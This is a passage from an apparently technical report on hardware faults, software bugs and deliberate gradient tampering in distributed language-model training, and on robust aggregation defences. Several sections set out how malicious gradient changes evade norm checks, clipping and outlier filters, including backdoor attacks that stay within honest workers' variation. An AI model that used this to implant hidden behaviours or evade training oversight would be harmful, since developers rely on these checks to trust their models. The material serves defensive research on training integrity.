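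### When the loss hardly moves at first

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 124 and 135 million weights, and corrupted 100,000 values in the output of one component at 1% of steps. They measured the largest rise in loss and the rise that remained at the end of training. The faults that caused the largest immediate rise were mostly not the ones whose effects lasted.

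Among forward-pass faults, those in attention's queries and keys did the most persistent damage. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, then compares the query with other tokens' keys to decide how much of each value to use. The model converts the resulting scores into shares between 0 and 1, so even a very wrong query cannot produce a very large output. Instead, the model gives weight to the wrong tokens, and its later updates reflect the mistake. The loss barely changed at first, but the difference persisted. Faults in the values and the feed-forward network caused larger jumps in loss that then faded.

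This seems to conflict with Altenbernd and colleagues' finding that the effects of forward-pass faults mostly fade. The results may differ partly because one team could detect smaller effects than the other. Xia and colleagues compared the final loss with differences between repeated healthy runs, which were at most about 0.0005. Altenbernd and colleagues used the variation between runs with different random starting points, which was about 0.006. A lasting rise of 0.002 would have been too small to distinguish from that variation, though Xia and colleagues would have detected it.

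In a second experiment, Xia and colleagues injected faults into both passes of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, with about one fault per step for the last 814 steps. Each fault corrupted either 10 or 100,000 values. They compared several protections, including an alarm that responds to loss spikes. The table shows how far the final loss rose above that of a fault-free run:

| Protection | Llama, 10 values | Llama, 100,000 values | Qwen, 10 values | Qwen, 100,000 values |
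|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | not finite | 0.0230 | not finite |
| Loss-spike alarm | 0.0172 | 0.115 | 0.0217 | 0.125 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 0.0108 | 0.0054 | 0.0139 | 0.0038 |
| TrainSDC | 0.0000 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 | 0.0006 |

The loss-spike alarm kept the heavily corrupted runs from collapsing, but it did almost nothing about the smaller faults. A person watching the loss curve would probably have done no better. If the losses of single sequences vary as much as in the earlier K2-Horizon estimate, the loss of each 48-sequence batch would normally fluctuate by about 0.1. A lasting rise of 0.02 would be hard to see without a fault-free run for comparison.

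TrainSDC got good results without detecting every fault. It computes the queries and keys twice, which caught every direct error in them, and checks the size of the signal at a few layers. Together, these checks flagged just over 40% of the forward-pass faults that corrupted 10 values and about 80% of those that corrupted 100,000.

Much of the protection against small faults came from a third measure, which makes backward-pass faults less harmful without detecting them. The software multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, then divides the gradients by the same number before the update. A random bit flip is more likely to shrink the scaled-up values than to enlarge them. On its own, this measure cut the final rise for small faults to 0.0003 in Llama and 0.0011 in Qwen. The full system slowed training by 1.65% for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen.

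Both injection studies model faults that come and go, and both stop early in training. Lei and colleagues traced every incident they detected to a lasting hardware defect, even though the errors appeared irregularly. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) models such defects more directly, by simulating thousands of permanent GPU faults in three number formats.

### Software bugs behind a falling loss

A software bug can corrupt training more consistently than a failing chip because it may produce the same error at every step. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that Amazon uses to check training software before a long run. In September and October 2026, they applied it to five models in three software frameworks and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning training continued without an error message while the loss fell.

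The system includes convergence checks, which train the full model for a short run to test whether it follows its recipe and stays stable to the end. These checks were the first to find 21 of the 61 problems, but only one of the 32 silent ones. At least 16 silent problems were present in runs that passed. Checks that compare one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the silent problems, and an AI agent found the other two by reading the code.

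Wen and colleagues deliberately looked at recently released models, whose software has had little use, and tried many combinations of settings, so these figures do not mean that half of all training runs contain silent errors. The counts are better evidence about the whole-run tests, which caught crashes and instability but missed almost everything else.

In one case, the software that loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, transposed some of its weight matrices, swapping rows and columns. The matrices were square, so their dimensions stayed the same. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed its convergence checks.

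The loss of 17.08 was worse than random guessing, since a model that gave each of its roughly 200,000 tokens the same probability would have had a loss of about 12.2. An engineer who knew the correct starting value would have seen the problem at once. The checks missed it because they tested whether the run was stable and not whether the loss had a plausible value. This case is therefore evidence against judging a loss curve by its stability alone, and weaker evidence that the curve itself looked normal.

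Other problems were harder to see:

- In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one small group of weights received eight times its correct gradient. If the group normally contributed a ten-thousandth of the squared gradient norm, the error would raise the logged norm by about 0.3%. AdamW's rescaling would also cancel much of the effect.
- In another test, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same, because the changes were too small for the 16-bit format to store. The loss looked normal.
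- After a restart, the optimizer for GLM-5.3-Flash lost count of its steps. The loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. The error was obvious in that comparison, but an operator with a single run would have had nothing to compare it with.
- The software for the same model left out the token that ends a reply when it calculated the loss. The model therefore received no training in when to stop, while the loss fell as usual.

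### How far the evidence applies to tampering

Normal curves do not prove that training was correct. But accidental faults cannot show that an attacker could implant a chosen behaviour. A backdoor needs coordinated changes that produce a particular response to a trigger, and a failing chip's errors are not directed at any such result. Small errors and drifting weights are not in themselves signs of a hidden behaviour either, since most of Ma and colleagues' faulty runs produced models of normal quality.

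The missing end-of-reply token is more like tampering, because omitting it at every step had a predictable effect on what the model learned. But the software still computed a valid gradient for a slightly wrong objective, whereas an attacker who alters gradients directly would first have to work out which changes produce the desired behaviour.

The hardware faults that showed up in the curves often involved enormous or invalid values, which an attacker would avoid. Operators would therefore probably notice a smaller share of tampering than of accidental faults.

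Some of the repairs also work only if the error is accidental. Recomputing a step can reveal a fault inside a GPU, because the second result usually differs from the first. If an attacker alters the gradient on its way between two sites, the worker will get the same correct result both times. Scaling the gradients to limit the damage from random bit flips would not help either, since an attacker can choose the altered values after seeing the scaled ones.

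Lei and colleagues found faults in computation and memory but none in communication, possibly because network links have error checks. The production count therefore includes no case of a message changing between machines, the event most relevant to an attacker who tampers with gradients in transit.

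## Why can a single altered gradient pass a norm check?

The largest gradient error that Ma and colleagues measured on a faulty machine was 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm. An error of that size raises the norm by the full 5.1% if it points in the same direction as the gradient, but by only about 0.13% if it is at right angles to the gradient.

### Errors along the gradient and across it

Write g for the correct gradient and e for the error. The squared length of the altered gradient is

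‖g + e‖² = ‖g‖² + 2 g·e + ‖e‖².

The inner product g·e is positive when the two vectors point in similar directions, negative when they point in opposite directions, and zero when they are at right angles. When it is zero, only ‖e‖² adds to the squared length. If the error is a fraction r of the gradient's length, the norm then grows by a factor of √(1 + r²), which is about 1 + r²/2 for small r. The effect is second-order, so an error ten times smaller changes the norm about a hundred times less.

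In the earlier two-weight example, the average gradient was (1.2, 1.6), with norm 2.0. An error of 5.1% has length 0.102. Along the gradient, it gives (1.261, 1.682), with norm 2.102. At right angles, it gives (1.118, 1.661), with norm 2.003. The difference remains large for bigger errors:

| Size of error | Rise in norm, error along the gradient | Rise in norm, error at right angles | Turn caused by the right-angle error |
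|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 5.1% | 0.13% | 2.9° |
| 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 5.7° |
| 25% | 25% | 3.1% | 14° |
| 50% | 50% | 12% | 27° |

A random error would nearly always be almost perpendicular to the gradient, because a vector with billions of entries has so many directions perpendicular to it. With 340 billion weights, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and a random direction is typically about 0.000002, where zero is an exact right angle. Hardware faults affect particular parts of the model, so the errors they cause don't point in random directions. The 5.1% figure gives the error's size but not its angle, so the actual change in the norm is unknown.

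Adding an error that points slightly against the original gradient can leave the norm exactly the same, and a norm check alone doesn't limit how far the gradient turns.

### What clipping limits

Clipping keeps a gradient's direction, so it removes an error along that direction but not one at right angles to it. With a limit of 1.0, the gradient with the first kind of error becomes (0.60, 0.80), the same as the correct gradient. The gradient with the right-angle error becomes (0.56, 0.83) and is still turned by 2.9 degrees. This remaining error is also the one that barely shows in the norm curve, while the error that clipping removes shows most clearly there.

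Clipping is more useful against very large errors. If an error a hundred times as long as the gradient enters the average, clipping scales the result down to the limit, which bounds the damage from a single step. But the clipped gradient still points almost entirely in the direction of the error, with little contribution from the honest workers.

Clipping was also rare in the largest K2-Horizon run, so on most steps an altered gradient could have had a larger norm, up to the limit, without being clipped.

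### How far apart honest gradients are

An operator could instead compare the workers' gradients with one another, but honest gradients also differ because each worker computes its gradient on different text. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise in more than 400 training runs, including language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights. Late in well-tuned language-model runs, the gradient noise scale (the ratio tr(Σ)/‖G‖² introduced earlier) was between about 0.5 million and 1 million tokens.

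With S for the noise scale, the earlier formula gives a worker that processes b tokens an expected squared gradient norm of

‖G‖² (1 + S/b).

Two honest workers have the full gradient G in common, but their noise is independent. The cosine of the angle between their gradients is therefore about 1/(1 + S/b), and the distance between them is about ‖G‖√(2S/b). The table applies these formulas to a batch of 4 million tokens and a noise scale of 1 million, with lengths as multiples of ‖G‖:

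| Contributors | Tokens each | Norm of one contribution | Angle between two | Distance between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 workers | 31,250 | 5.7 | 88° | 8.0 |
| 8 groups of workers | 500,000 | 1.7 | 71° | 2.0 |
| 2 sites | 2 million | 1.2 | 48° | 1.0 |

If one of 128 workers changed its gradient by the full length of G, the change would be only an eighth of the usual distance between two honest workers' gradients. Averaging would shrink its effect on the update to 1/128 of the length of G, so one worker can do little harm this way. The risk is greater if many workers make the same change, or if one altered message carries a large share of the batch.

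Combining workers into larger groups reduces the noise but leaves fewer contributions to compare. With only two sites, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) lists published training layouts with 6 to 192 equivalent workers to compare.

Measurements on image models also show large angles between gradients. *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization* (2024) compared gradients from small batches while training ResNet18, a small image network. The gradients were nearly at right angles to each other early and late in training. Late in training, some pointed partly in opposite directions, most strongly on a dataset with labelling errors.

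The spread in a large language model could be much smaller than in the table. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* found noise scales several orders of magnitude below the largest batch that did not harm training. It put that batch at about 17 million tokens late in the run, which implies a noise scale of tens of thousands of tokens at most. With a noise scale of 10,000 tokens, the gradients of the 128 workers would be only about 41 degrees apart.

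An operator also can't copy a figure for the spread from another run. Aach and colleagues found that the measured noise scale varied by nearly a factor of ten with the learning rate. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) found that the noise grows as the weights move away from their starting values. The operator would have to keep measuring the spread during training, and compromised workers could inflate that measurement.

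### Rules that replace the average

Three well-known rules for robust aggregation work as follows:

- **Median:** for each weight, take the middle of the workers' values.
- **Trimmed mean:** for each weight, discard a set number of the highest and lowest values and average the rest.
- **Krum:** use the whole gradient of one worker, chosen because it lies closest to most of the others.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that the median and Krum can fail even when every worker is honest, because the middle of a distribution can differ from its average. In their simplest example, an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0, but both rules always return +1 or −1, however many workers there are. In another example, skewed values have an average of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and adding workers does not close the gap.

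They also trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with each class half as common as the one before. Each of the 16 workers used one image at a time. With the median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common classes and reached 75% accuracy, which was their share of the data. The trimmed mean avoided this failure.

Karimireddy and colleagues expect similar trouble in language tasks, where extreme gradients are common. They consider these rules safer for standard image tasks with large batches. A language model with the equivalent failure would probably learn rare material poorly, such as a language that appears in few documents.

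Suppose a share δ of the workers is bad and the expected squared distance between two honest gradients is at most ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues show that, for some distributions of honest gradients, even the best rule has an expected squared error of at least δρ². In the 128-worker example, ρ is 8 times the length of G, so if a tenth of the workers were bad, the error could be about 2.5 times the length of G. Many kinds of noise would allow a smaller error than this worst case. If more than half of the workers are bad, the error has no upper limit.

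Tests on language models are still small. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) trained a model with 38 million weights on simple children's stories, with two of nine workers corrupted. They combined the workers' vectors using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With Muon, a recent optimizer, the strongest attack in this test raised the loss by 0.033 per byte of text.

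In twelve other comparisons under mild attacks, plain averaging did at least as well as the geometric median. Against a stronger attack designed for the geometric median, the median did better than averaging but still lost substantial accuracy. Malinovsky and colleagues describe their experiments as checks on simulated workers, not a guarantee of security in real deployments.

### Changes within the honest spread

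A rule that rejects outliers must tolerate the ordinary differences between honest workers' gradients. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that malicious changes could stay within those differences and pass the leading defences of the time, including the trimmed mean, Krum, and Bulyan, which combines the other two. The attacker did not need access to the honest workers' data.

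In the main tests, the attacker controlled 12 of the 51 workers (24%), and in one test it controlled 20%. The models were small image classifiers, with about 80,000 weights for MNIST and 1 million for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The workers trained locally and sent their new weights after each round, a little like the sites in DiLoCo.

In the backdoor tests, the attacker tried to make the model give a chosen answer to one particular image or to any image with a certain pattern. With any of the three defences in place, the attack on the pattern succeeded on at least 80% of test images. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images, with a range where the two kinds of backdoor gave different results:

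| Aggregation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Plain average | 95.4–96.0% | 58.4–59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3–95.4% | 55.6–57.9% |
| Krum | 95.2–95.3% | 52.5–54.4% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9–54.2% |

With a defence in place, ordinary accuracy under attack was less than one percentage point below the no-attack baseline on MNIST, and about 2 to 8 points below it on CIFAR-10. The baseline used plain averaging, so the defences themselves may have caused some of the drop. Baruch and colleagues argue that an operator training a model for a new task would not know what accuracy to expect. An operator with a comparable earlier run would probably notice an 8-point drop.

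Plain averaging sometimes limited the attack better than the defences did, because it diluted the malicious values with those of all the honest workers. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor pattern produced the attacker's answer for 7% of images with plain averaging and 81% with the trimmed mean. But in an MNIST test with larger changes, the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging too.

These results are strong evidence against relying on the three rules, but weaker evidence about large language models. The attacker controlled a far larger share of the training than one captured server would in a run with thousands of machines. In a run split between two sites, though, each site supplies half of the gradient, so altering one site's total would affect a larger share than in any of these tests. An attacker intercepting the link between the sites would see only totals, and so would know less about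 how honest workers' gradients differ. The defences also checked each round separately, although small changes can accumulate over many rounds.

### Norm limits, layer norms and worker disagreement

One response is to limit the norm of each worker's contribution before averaging. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. In the main test of norm limits, one of the 30 was an attacker who knew the limit and wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones.

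Most honest updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, and it lets one participant in 30 move the average by at most 0.1 in any direction. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack, but adding a small amount of random noise to the update helped suppress the backdoor.

The limit doesn't restrict a gradient's direction, and Sun and colleagues warn that better attacks may exist within it. The limit is also less restrictive when honest gradients are noisy. In the 128-worker example, a typical honest gradient is 5.7 times as long as G, so the limit has to be at least that high to leave most honest gradients alone. A quarter of the workers could then together contribute an error 1.4 times as long as G.

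Adding noise becomes harder with more weights. If a model has d weights and each receives independent noise of typical size s, the total noise has a length of about s√d. With 340 billion weights, noise of just 0.00001 per weight has a length of about 5.8, almost six times K2-Horizon's clipping limit. A result from a small digit classifier is therefore weak evidence of how much noise a large language model could tolerate.

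Another response is to check the norm of each layer separately. Suppose a layer accounts for 1% of the squared gradient norm, so its own norm is a tenth of the total. If the 5.1% error falls entirely within that layer and at right angles to its gradient, the layer's norm rises by about 12%, while the whole model's norm rises by only 0.13%. If the error is spread evenly over all the layers, checking them separately makes it no easier to find.

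*LEGATO* (Varma, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the gradient norms of each layer to reduce the effect of bad gradients without rejecting any worker. It tracks how much the workers' norms in each layer vary from round to round. In layers where the norms vary more, it gives less weight to each worker's new gradient and more to the average of that worker's past gradients.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. When four workers sent random noise of moderate size and each worker had images of only one class, the method gave better accuracy than the median or Krum. It also withstood a published attack by 11 workers that defeated Krum, but plain averaging withstood it too, so that test is little evidence of the method's advantage.

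Varma and colleagues acknowledge that extreme values remain a weakness. The method adjusts layers according to their norms, so it also cannot directly detect a change in direction that leaves those norms steady. Storage would be a problem at scale, since a 340-billion-weight model with 128 workers and ten past gradients stored for each would need about 870 terabytes at two bytes per value.

The remaining proposal is to measure disagreement between workers directly. *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines three measures for each step: the standard deviation of the workers' losses, the standard deviation of their gradient norms, and the average cosine similarity between pairs of gradients. Li, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion weights on eight chips in one machine.

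In one run, all the chips used the same random seed and a coordinated data order. In a second run, one chip had a different seed, and in a third, each chip had its own. The spread of losses and gradient norms grew as the seeds diverged, but the average loss barely reflected the disagreement. The test involved no attacker, and the figures show only losses and norms, so they do not test the measure most relevant to direction. Harmless changes in randomness can also increase the spread, so a high spread is not in itself a sign of tampering.

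The average cosine doesn't require every pair of workers to exchange gradients. If N workers have gradients of similar length a and their average has length A, the mean cosine is approximately

(N A²/a² − 1)/(N − 1).

This formula uses only norms, so the average cosine can miss similar changes to the ordinary norm check. An error at right angles to the average gradient barely changes A, so it barely changes the average cosine. Averaging over pairs can also hide a much cruder change. In the 128-worker example, reversing one worker's gradient would lower the average cosine only from about 0.030 to 0.029.

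Comparing each worker's gradient with the average of the others would reveal that reversal more clearly, because an honest worker's cosine similarity would be about 0.16 and the reversed worker's would be about −0.16. A smaller change could still leave the cosine within the normal range for honest workers.

Like the loss, all three measures are taken before the exchange, so they miss a message altered in transit at that step. A compromised worker could also report false values. Wang reduces the variation between honest workers by giving equivalent workers the same input and randomness in a separate replay, then looks for a result that differs from the majority. This makes small faults inside a worker easier to find but, like recomputing a step, could miss a change made only to messages in transit.

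## What happens when small alterations are repeated over thousands of steps?

A change too small to notice in one step can add up over many. If an attacker adds the same small vector to the gradient at every step, the additions accumulate, while gradient noise partly cancels because its direction varies from step to step. After enough steps, the accumulated additions are larger than the accumulated noise.

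### How a constant bias outgrows the noise

Suppose each gradient has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ along some direction, and an attacker adds a constant bias b along the same direction. After T steps, the biases add up to bT. The variances of independent errors also add up, so the total noise has a variance of Tσ² and a standard deviation of σ√T. The ratio of accumulated bias to accumulated noise is

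bT / (σ√T) = (b/σ)√T.

For a bias of 0.05 standard deviations per step, the sums grow as follows, in units of σ:

| Steps | Accumulated bias | Typical accumulated noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| 450,000 | 22,500 | 671 | 34 |

The last row corresponds to the length of the largest K2-Horizon run. Halving the bias would quadruple the number of steps needed to reach the same ratio.

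The arithmetic also works for whole gradients, with b as the length of the added vector and σ as the typical length of the noise. The added vector and the noise are nearly at right angles, so their sum after T steps has a length of about √(Tσ² + T²b²). The bias raises this length by 0.1% after one step and by 41% after 400. After 10,000 steps, the sum is about five times as long as it would be without the bias. Checking the length of a sum of thousands of gradients can therefore reveal tampering that is almost impossible to detect from the length of one.

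However, the result depends on how widely the bias is spread. If every weight has a bias of 0.05 standard deviations, the added vector is 5% as long as the noise at each step. If only one of 340 billion weights is biased by that amount, and the noise is spread evenly over all of them, the accumulated bias after 450,000 steps is less than a ten-thousandth as long as the accumulated noise. A defender who knew which weight to check would find the bias easily, but comparing whole gradients would not reveal it.

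### What a record of each worker reveals

The same sum can expose an attacker if the defender records it separately for each worker. Suppose one of 128 workers adds the bias. Averaging over the workers divides the bias by 128 but the noise by only about 11. The accumulated bias therefore takes about 51,000 steps to match the noise in the averaged gradient, compared with 400 steps in that worker's own record.

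The advantage disappears if many workers act together. If 13 of the 128 add the same bias, the bias matches the noise in the averaged gradient after about 300 steps, slightly sooner than it does in any single record.

A practical test also has to avoid false alarms. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training on Edge Devices*, give the number of observations needed to detect a constant bias in one participant as

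K ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / ‖b‖².

z₁ depends on the acceptable false-alarm rate and z₂ on the acceptable chance of missing the bias. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.05 standard deviations requires about 3,100 observations. But testing 128 honest workers at that rate would produce about six false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm among them at 5% requires about 7,700 observations. Repeating the test throughout a run would require even more.

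Behfar and Mortier study federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and may join only occasionally. A participant who joined one round in a hundred would need about 770,000 rounds to provide 7,700 observations. A worker in a data centre sends a gradient at every step, so records are far more useful there. The records have to be tied to the physical machine, because a restart can assign a worker's place to different hardware.

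Comparing workers can't reveal an error they all share. If the training software leaves out the end-of-reply token on every machine, as in one of the bugs Wen and colleagues found, no worker's record differs from the others.

### Why forgetting who sent what leaves an error

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a limit on methods that keep no record of which worker sent which gradient. Their theorem covers every method whose result stays the same if the workers' names are shuffled at each step, including plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. It also covers ordinary momentum when the optimizer applies it after combining the gradients, because although momentum uses past gradients, the information about who sent them is gone by then.

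For any such method, there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order

δσ²/μ,

however long training continues. Here δ is the share of bad workers and σ² is the variance of one honest worker's gradient. The strong-convexity constant μ is the smallest curvature of the loss, which in this problem has the shape of a single bowl.

The proof constructs two situations that the method cannot tell apart. Take a model with one weight, x, and 1,000 workers, with μ and σ both equal to 1:

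- **All workers are honest.** Each gradient has a 99% chance of being x and a 1% chance of being x − 10, perhaps because of rare but important data. The average gradient is x − 0.1, so the best weight is 0.1.
- **Sixty workers are bad.** Every honest gradient is x, so the best weight is 0. At each step, some of the bad workers send x − 10, as many times as that value would have appeared if everyone were honest. On average that is ten times per step.

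The method receives the same collection of numbers either way, so it returns the same weight, which can't be both 0 and 0.1. The best compromise, 0.05, leaves an excess loss of 0.00125 in both cases. With a curvature of 0.01 instead of 1, the excess would be a hundred times larger.

Per-worker records resolve the ambiguity. If all 1,000 workers are honest, each sends the unusual value at about 1% of steps. If sixty are dishonest, those sixty send it at about 17% of steps on average, and the other 940 never do.

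This works only if the bad workers stay the same. If different workers can be bad at each step, the unusual values can come from all 1,000 workers at the same rate as in the honest case, so the records look the same too. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the bound then applies to every method, with or without memory. They suggest registering participants so that nobody can take on a new identity. Registration alone wouldn't stop an attacker who alters messages in transit on a network that all the workers use, because each altered message could carry a different honest worker's name.

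The theorem describes a worst case, and Malinovsky and colleagues point out that it does not mean every memoryless method fails on every problem. It also requires at least 4(1 + ln T) bad workers, which is 57 for a run of 450,000 steps, so it doesn't cover a single captured server. The error it describes is a higher loss, not a hidden behaviour.

### Worker momentum with centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a defence that gives each worker a memory and limits how far any worker can move the result. At each step:

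1. Each worker updates a running average of its own gradients and sends that average instead of the latest gradient.
2. The server takes its previous combined result as a reference point and computes the difference between each worker's vector and that point.
3. It shortens any difference longer than a set radius τ to length τ.
4. It adds the average of these differences to the reference point and uses the result to update the weights.

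If v is the reference point and xᵢ is the vector from worker i, the new result for n workers is

v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

Ordinary clipping shrinks the averaged gradient towards zero, whereas centered clipping limits how far each worker's contribution can be from the previous result. No worker can therefore move the new result by more than τ/n, where τ is the clipping threshold and n is the number of workers.

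Centered clipping limits the effect of large changes but doesn't remove small ones. In a two-weight example, let the previous result be (1.2, 1.6) and the radius 1. Two honest workers send (1.0, 2.0) and (1.4, 1.2), which average to (1.2, 1.6), and a bad worker sends (1.2, −8.4). The plain average of all three is (1.2, −1.73), which reverses the direction of the second weight's update. Centered clipping shortens the bad worker's difference from the previous result to the radius, giving (1.2, 1.27). If the bad worker instead sends (1.2, 0.7), the difference is already within the radius, so the server doesn't shorten it. The result is (1.2, 1.3), almost as far from the honest average.

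Momentum deals with the small changes by bringing the honest vectors closer together. A bad worker can still send anything, but it has less honest variation to hide in. If each new average keeps a share β of the old one, independent noise shrinks to √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) of its original size:

| Share of old average kept | Honest noise remaining | Bias of 0.05 as a multiple of that noise |
|---|---|---|
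| None | 100% | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 7% | 0.7 |
| 0.999 | 2% | 2.2 |

At the common momentum setting of 0.9, the bias is still well within the noise. Higher momentum makes it detectable but gives more weight to older gradients, which workers computed before the weights changed. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof therefore combines high momentum with a low learning rate.

With these choices, the guaranteed error shrinks towards zero as training continues, instead of levelling off above zero. The bound on the average squared gradient is of order √((σ²/T)(1/n + δ)). With 128 workers (n = 128) and a tenth of them bad (δ = 0.1), reaching a given bound would take about 14 times as many steps as with no bad workers, ignoring constants.

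But those constants are large. For centered clipping with at most 10% bad workers, the proof bounds the expected squared error by 4,000δρ², where δ is the fraction of bad workers and ρ is the typical distance between honest vectors. At 10%, this allows an error 20 times that distance. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten the bound, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its size.

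In their experiments, 25 workers trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. The main text lists 5 bad workers for most attacks and 11 for one, while the appendix lists 11 for all of them. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centered clipping, lost substantial accuracy against Baruch and colleagues' attack. Momentum generally helped all the rules. Centered clipping with momentum did best in nearly every test, and against the two attacks that build up over time, its accuracy was very close to that of training without an attacker.

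In a further test without momentum, accuracy was similar for clipping radii from 0.1 to 1,000. Karimireddy and colleagues take this as a sign of stability. But a radius of 1,000 would probably leave every gradient unclipped, which makes the rule a plain average. Clipping may therefore have made little difference in that test.

### A filter on accumulated deviations

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the difference between linear and square-root growth more directly. Their system removes workers whose gradients drift too far from the others over time:

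1. For each worker, the server keeps a sum of its gradients over a short window of steps and another over a long one.
2. In each window, it looks for a worker whose sum lies close to those of more than half the workers, and uses that sum as a reference.
3. It removes any worker whose sum is too far from the reference in either window.
4. It averages the current gradients of the remaining workers and updates the weights.

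The permitted distance grows with the square root of the window length, as accumulated honest noise does. The sum of a constant bias grows in proportion to the length, so it eventually exceeds the limit. In one test, a bad worker behaved honestly at first, and its deviation grew like an honest worker's. Once it began to attack, its deviation grew linearly.

In the main tests, ten workers, four of them bad, trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Against Baruch and colleagues' attack, the filter removed all four bad workers within 150 steps. At step 100, any two honest workers' sums were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while every bad worker's sum was at least 12.5 from every honest worker's. The bias in this test was several times larger than 0.05 standard deviations, and a smaller bias would take much longer to find.

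Training on the honest workers alone gave 91.7% accuracy. The table compares the filter with two memoryless rules:

| Attack | Bad workers removed by filter | Filter | Median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues' attack | All 4 | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% |
| Reversed gradients | All 4 | 92.1% | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| Gradients for wrong labels | None | 92.4% | 31.9% | 83.1% |
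| Outdated gradients | None | 91.4% | 29.4% | 74.4% |
| Attack designed to stay within the filter's limits | None | 89.3% | 21.4% | 23.1% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the filter's advantage. In these tests, the geometric median used one worker's gradient, computed from only ten images, while the filter averaged the gradients of all the workers it had not excluded. Wrong labels did not harm the filter, but they left the geometric median about nine points below the honest baseline. Under reversed gradients, plain averaging reached 81.4%, well above either memoryless rule.

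The filter removed no workers in three of the five tests. Wrong labels and outdated gradients barely reduced accuracy in these tests. The attack designed for the filter lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 60.0%. When the changes were slightly larger, the filter began to remove some bad workers, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to 92.1%.

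Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that a worker who stays within the limits can't do much to slow training. Their proof concerns the training loss, and the tests measured only ordinary accuracy, so neither shows whether such a worker could install a backdoor. Doing that might take far less influence than visibly lowering accuracy.

The windows lasted about 500 and 3,000 steps. Over 3,000 steps, a bias of 0.05 standard deviations per step adds up to 2.7 times the typical noise over the same period, so a much smaller bias could go undetected in every window. A single window covering the whole run would detect smaller biases, but an attacker could concentrate the deviation permitted for the whole run into a short period. Allen-Zhu and colleagues showed that this attack could defeat an earlier filter of this kind.

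With windows, the server can also readmit all workers periodically. This lets a machine return after a temporary fault and helps the filter cope if good and bad workers swap identities between windows. With these resets, the filter kept its accuracy against Baruch and colleagues' attack. Karimireddy and colleagues object that permanent removal is risky and that periodic resets make the method sensitive to the chosen window.

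They also object to the proof's assumption that every honest gradient stays within a fixed distance of the average. Allen-Zhu and colleagues reply that the result still holds if very large deviations are possible but extremely rare. Even this weaker assumption may be too strict for language models, because an honest worker that received unusual text could exceed the limit.

The stronger assumption gives a better guarantee. With 128 workers, a tenth of them bad, training needs about 2.3 times as many steps instead of 14 times, again ignoring constants.

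Using either defence on a large language model would require changing how workers exchange gradients, because both need each worker's contribution separately and the usual ring scheme doesn't provide that. The filter also has to store a sum as large as the gradient for every worker and window. With 128 workers and 340 billion weights, each window would take about 87 terabytes at two bytes per value, and sums over thousands of steps would probably need greater precision.

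### Later objections and replies

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) found a weakness in centered clipping and proposed clipping groups of workers in sequence, though this fix also has limits. In federated learning more broadly, *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites work in which consistent changes over many rounds overcame several leading defences.

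Another problem is that the proof for centered clipping sets the clipping radius according to the spread of honest gradients, which the server doesn't know. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) shows why a fixed radius can't replace that knowledge. Suppose 90 honest workers all send exactly 0, ten bad workers send half the radius, and the reference point starts at 0. The server clips nothing and returns a twentieth of the radius, whereas the median would return 0. A fixed radius therefore can't guarantee an error proportional to the honest spread, since the error here is nonzero even though the spread is zero.

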